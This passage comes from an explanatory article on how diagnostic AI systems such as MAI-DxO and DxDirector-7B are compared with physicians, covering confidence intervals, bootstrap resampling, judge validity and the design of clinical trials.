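| Conference cases, physicians with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47 |
| Conference cases, physicians without references | 83.2% | About 22% | 61 |
| Emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | 34 |

MAI-DxO achieved its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5, and further tests with GPT-5.5 showed improvements.

Physicians were about 14 points more accurate when they could use reference materials, so the 2025 ban on searching had made them look considerably weaker than they are at work. Still, the references closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. Some physicians with internet access might have found the published case, but that would have raised their scores, so it can't explain MAI-DxO's lead. Evaluators who allow searching can log the pages that physicians open and exclude any case whose source someone found.

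The gap was narrowest on the emergency admissions, where the physicians did better than they had on the conference cases and MAI-DxO did slightly worse. This comparison is more relevant for most hospitals, but it may still overstate the gap for a family doctor, whose patients are often healthy or have something minor.

#### Generalists, specialists and teams

The main objection to both versions of the study is that no specialists took part. According to Yildirim, the researchers "would expect the performance gap to narrow" against specialists. In practice, a family doctor who suspects cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who directs the later tests. In SDBench, the family doctor has to choose those tests alone and name the exact disease.

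Replacing the generalists with specialists would create a different problem, because the conference cases cover most of medicine and a heart specialist would lack the expertise for many of them. The evaluators could send each case to the right kind of specialist, but choosing that specialist requires an idea of the diagnosis, so the choice would give the physician a hint.

Nori and colleagues ask whether such broad models should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on the decision the evaluation should inform. In a remote clinic with one generalist, the alternative to the model is that generalist with whatever books and internet access the clinic has. In a large hospital, the alternative is a generalist who can consult specialists, and no version of SDBench has tested that. An evaluator could test this by letting each generalist send a written question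 to a specialist of their choice, who would see only the findings gathered so far. The generalist would then have to recognise which specialist the patient needs, as in a real hospital.

### Many diagnoses from few physicians

The 21 physicians in the 2025 study produced 764 diagnoses, with an accuracy of 19.9%. If all the diagnoses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be plus or minus 2.8 points, but the true uncertainty is larger.

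- A strong physician tends to be right on many cases and a weak one wrong on many, so 36 diagnoses by one person say less about physicians in general than 36 diagnoses by 36 people.
- Nearly everyone will miss some cases and solve others. About 14 physicians diagnosed each case, and their results on it will tend to agree.

The best physician scored 41%, which suggests that the physicians differed in skill. If all 21 were equally good and each took 36 cases, the top score would usually reach only about 33% by luck.

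An approximate formula combines these effects. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points:

variance of the average ≈ (spread between physicians)² / 21 + (spread between cases)² / 56 + (remaining spread)² / 764

With made-up but plausible spreads of 8, 25 and 30 points, the variance is 3.0 + 11.2 + 1.2 = 15.4. The standard error is its square root, 3.9 points, and the interval is plus or minus 7.7 points, almost three times as wide as the one from the simple calculation.

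Under the same assumptions, the formula also implies that adding cases would narrow the interval much more than collecting more diagnoses of the same cases. If all 21 physicians had completed all 56 cases, the interval would have narrowed only from 7.7 to 7.6 points. Spreading the same 764 diagnoses over 112 cases would have narrowed it to 6.1.

#### Resampling physicians and cases together

The bootstrap can account for both effects without anyone having to estimate the spreads. The evaluators put the results in a grid with one row for each physician and one column for each case. SDBench's grid has 21 × 56 = 1,176 cells, and 764 of them are filled. A smaller invented grid shows the method:

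| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician P | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Physician Q | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Physician R | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The physicians are right in 4 of 12 cells (33%) and the model in 3 of 4 (75%), so the model leads by 42 points. The resampling works like this:

1. Draw three physicians at random, putting each back before drawing the next. Suppose the draw is P, P and R.
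2. Draw four cases in the same way, for example 1, 1, 3 and 4.
3. Build a new grid from these rows and columns. P's result on case 1 now counts four times, because P and case 1 each came up twice.
4. Calculate both scores on the new grid. The physicians are right in 8 of 12 cells (67%) and the model in 3 of 4 (75%), so the lead is 8 points.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the leads as the interval.

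If a physician skipped a case, that cell stays empty and counts for neither the physicians nor the model. This method tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide, which is the safer error when claiming that a model beats doctors.

This doesn't undermine SDBench's main result, because a 60-point gap is far larger than any plausible interval. It does matter for small gaps and for any claim about how much reference materials help, since such a claim compares one set of physician scores with another.

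### DxDirector-7B and the borrowed physician score

On the 344 conference cases, Xu and colleagues compare DxDirector-7B's score of 38.4% with 32.5% for physicians and conclude that the model outperforms them. A caption in their preprint credits the physician score to an earlier study, and they didn't test any physicians on these cases themselves. They also cite that study for the finding that o1-preview beats people at final diagnosis.

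That study is probably Brodeur and colleagues (2024). According to Nori and colleagues, it presented the conference cases to a model as fixed summaries. If the physicians also received summaries, they had far more information than DxDirector-7B, which started from a vague complaint, and the model's lead would be more impressive. But a different judge, selection of cases or answer format could raise or lower the physicians' score, and measuring that effect would require testing physicians in the same evaluation.

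The 5.9-point lead is also small enough to be chance. If the physicians' 32.5% came from 344 independent diagnoses, the 95% interval for the lead would run from about −1 to +13 points, and it would be wider if a few physicians had made many diagnoses each. Xu and colleagues also call the commercial models "statistically inferior" to physicians, but the data don't support this for GPT-4o. It scored 30.8%, with an interval from 25.9% to 35.7% that includes the physicians' score.

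Physicians have scored 19.9%, about 22%, 32.5% and 36.1% on cases from the same journal series. DxDirector-7B's 38.4% is nearly twice the lowest of these scores but about level with the highest, so comparing it with a physician score from another paper can't show whether it is more accurate than physicians.

### DxDirector-7B and the hospital specialists

The second comparison used 160 inpatients from nine departments of a leading Chinese hospital. Xu and colleagues simulated each stay from its records with two GPT-4o programs. One played the patient, and the other played the specialist who carried out the model's requests. Human specialists and the models diagnosed the same patients without seeing each other's answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored from 0 to 10 how closely each model's diagnosis matched the specialist's. A GPT-4o program also judged whether the model's diagnosis could replace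 the specialist's.

DxDirector-7B had the highest agreement score in all nine departments. Its replacement rate, the share of cases with a "yes", varied:

| Department | Replacement rate |
|---|---|
| Cardiovascular medicine | 75% |
| Infectious diseases, gastroenterology, pain management, pulmonology, endocrinology | 60% to 66.7% |
| Dermatology, general surgery | No more than 50% |

Xu and colleagues contrast these rates with those of the other models, which "fail to outperform specialist physicians". But this design can't show that any model outperforms a specialist, because the specialist's diagnosis is the reference and a model can at best agree with it every time. If a specialist misdiagnosed a patient and the model got it right, the model would lose points. To compare the two fairly, evaluators need a reference that neither side supplied, such as a biopsy result or the diagnosis after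 months of follow-up.

Each department also has only about 18 patients, so a replacement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The ranking of the departments could easily change with new patients.

#### What the physicians checked

To check the two judges, which were also competitors, three physicians reviewed a random 10% of the cases. Two statistics summarise the result.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.83 between the physicians' and the judges' rankings of the models means the two rankings put about 11 in 12 pairs of models in the same order. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores agree, was 0.79 among the three physicians, so their scores were fairly consistent.

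This is reasonable evidence that DxDirector-7B's first place doesn't come from a quirk of the judges, but much weaker evidence for the replacement rates. A judge that overrated every model by the same amount would still rank them correctly, so the tau would be high even if physicians would have accepted only half of DxDirector-7B's cardiovascular diagnoses. Testing the 75% would require physicians to answer the same yes-or-no question as the GPT-4o program, and the evaluators to publish how often the two agreed.

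A better question for the physicians would be the one behind the SDBench judge's cutoff: would the model's diagnosis change the patient's treatment?

### Evidence from real patients

Some researchers have moved from published cases to patients in emergency departments. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. Yildirim adds that researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran the study, and that the model beat physicians at triage, when staff first assess how urgently each patient needs care. Doctors know least about a patient at triage, so the result fits the idea that models can help early in a workup.

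Real cases make the mix of diseases more realistic, but they don't show what happens when a model takes part in care. epocrates recommends treating such models as an aid until researchers have validated them prospectively, meaning on new patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that any real use of MAI-DxO would first need clinical testing, and Dominic King said in October 2026 that testing at Beth Israel Deaconess would begin within a couple of months, according to Yildirim. Reuters reports that the researchers will test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms. Triage aims to find the patients who can't wait, and an exact diagnosis can come later, so good SDBench scores are only indirect evidence that the system will triage well.

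#### Silent and live trials

A silent trial is the safest way to start. The model receives what the staff know about each patient and records its answer, but nobody treating the patient sees it. Physicians later compare both the model's and the staff's answers with what each patient turned out to have.

A silent trial can't be a full-process evaluation because the model sees only the results of tests that doctors ordered. Evaluations that use hospital records have the same limitation. If the model requests a ferritin test that the doctors didn't order, there is no result to give it, and drawing extra blood for the evaluation would need the patient's consent. Seeing where the model's own requests lead requires a live trial in which staff carry them out and a doctor can refuse any test that is dangerous or pointless.

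#### When a doctor uses the model

A live trial can also measure how doctors respond to a model's advice, which a contest between the two can't predict. Take 100 patients and accuracies close to those on the emergency cases, with invented overlaps:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 40 | 7 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 40 | 13 |

The doctor is right in 47 cases and the model in 80, including 40 that both get right. A doctor who always followed the model would be right in 80, and one who could always tell which answer was right would be right in 87. A doctor who switched to the model's answer in three out of five disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad, would be right in about 67 (40 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 7). Testing doctors and a model separately on simulated cases does not show which of these results would occur if doctors used the model.

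Using AI may also change how well doctors work without it. Yildirim mentions a 2025 study of doctors who used AI to look for possible cancers during colonoscopies. When the researchers took the tool away, the doctors did worse than before they started using it. If the same happened with diagnostic advice, a hospital would come to depend on the model more than early results suggested, and working without the model could be riskier than it was before the hospital adopted it.

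Researchers can test whether patients benefit by randomly assigning them to doctors with or without the model's advice. Randomizing whole shifts is often better than randomizing single patients, because a doctor who learns something from the model's advice on one patient may use it on a later patient in the group without advice. The analysis then has to group patients by shift, just as cases in SDBench have to be grouped by physician.

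Such trials have to be large because serious harm from a missed diagnosis is uncommon. If this harm affects 2% of patients and the model would halve that rate, researchers need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assign whole shifts instead of individual patients. They also need to count unnecessary tests, false alarms and delays in both groups. The invented woman's case would count as a success if the model prompted an earlier colonoscopy, but a trial would also include the many tired patients who had the same procedure and had nothing wrong with their bowels.
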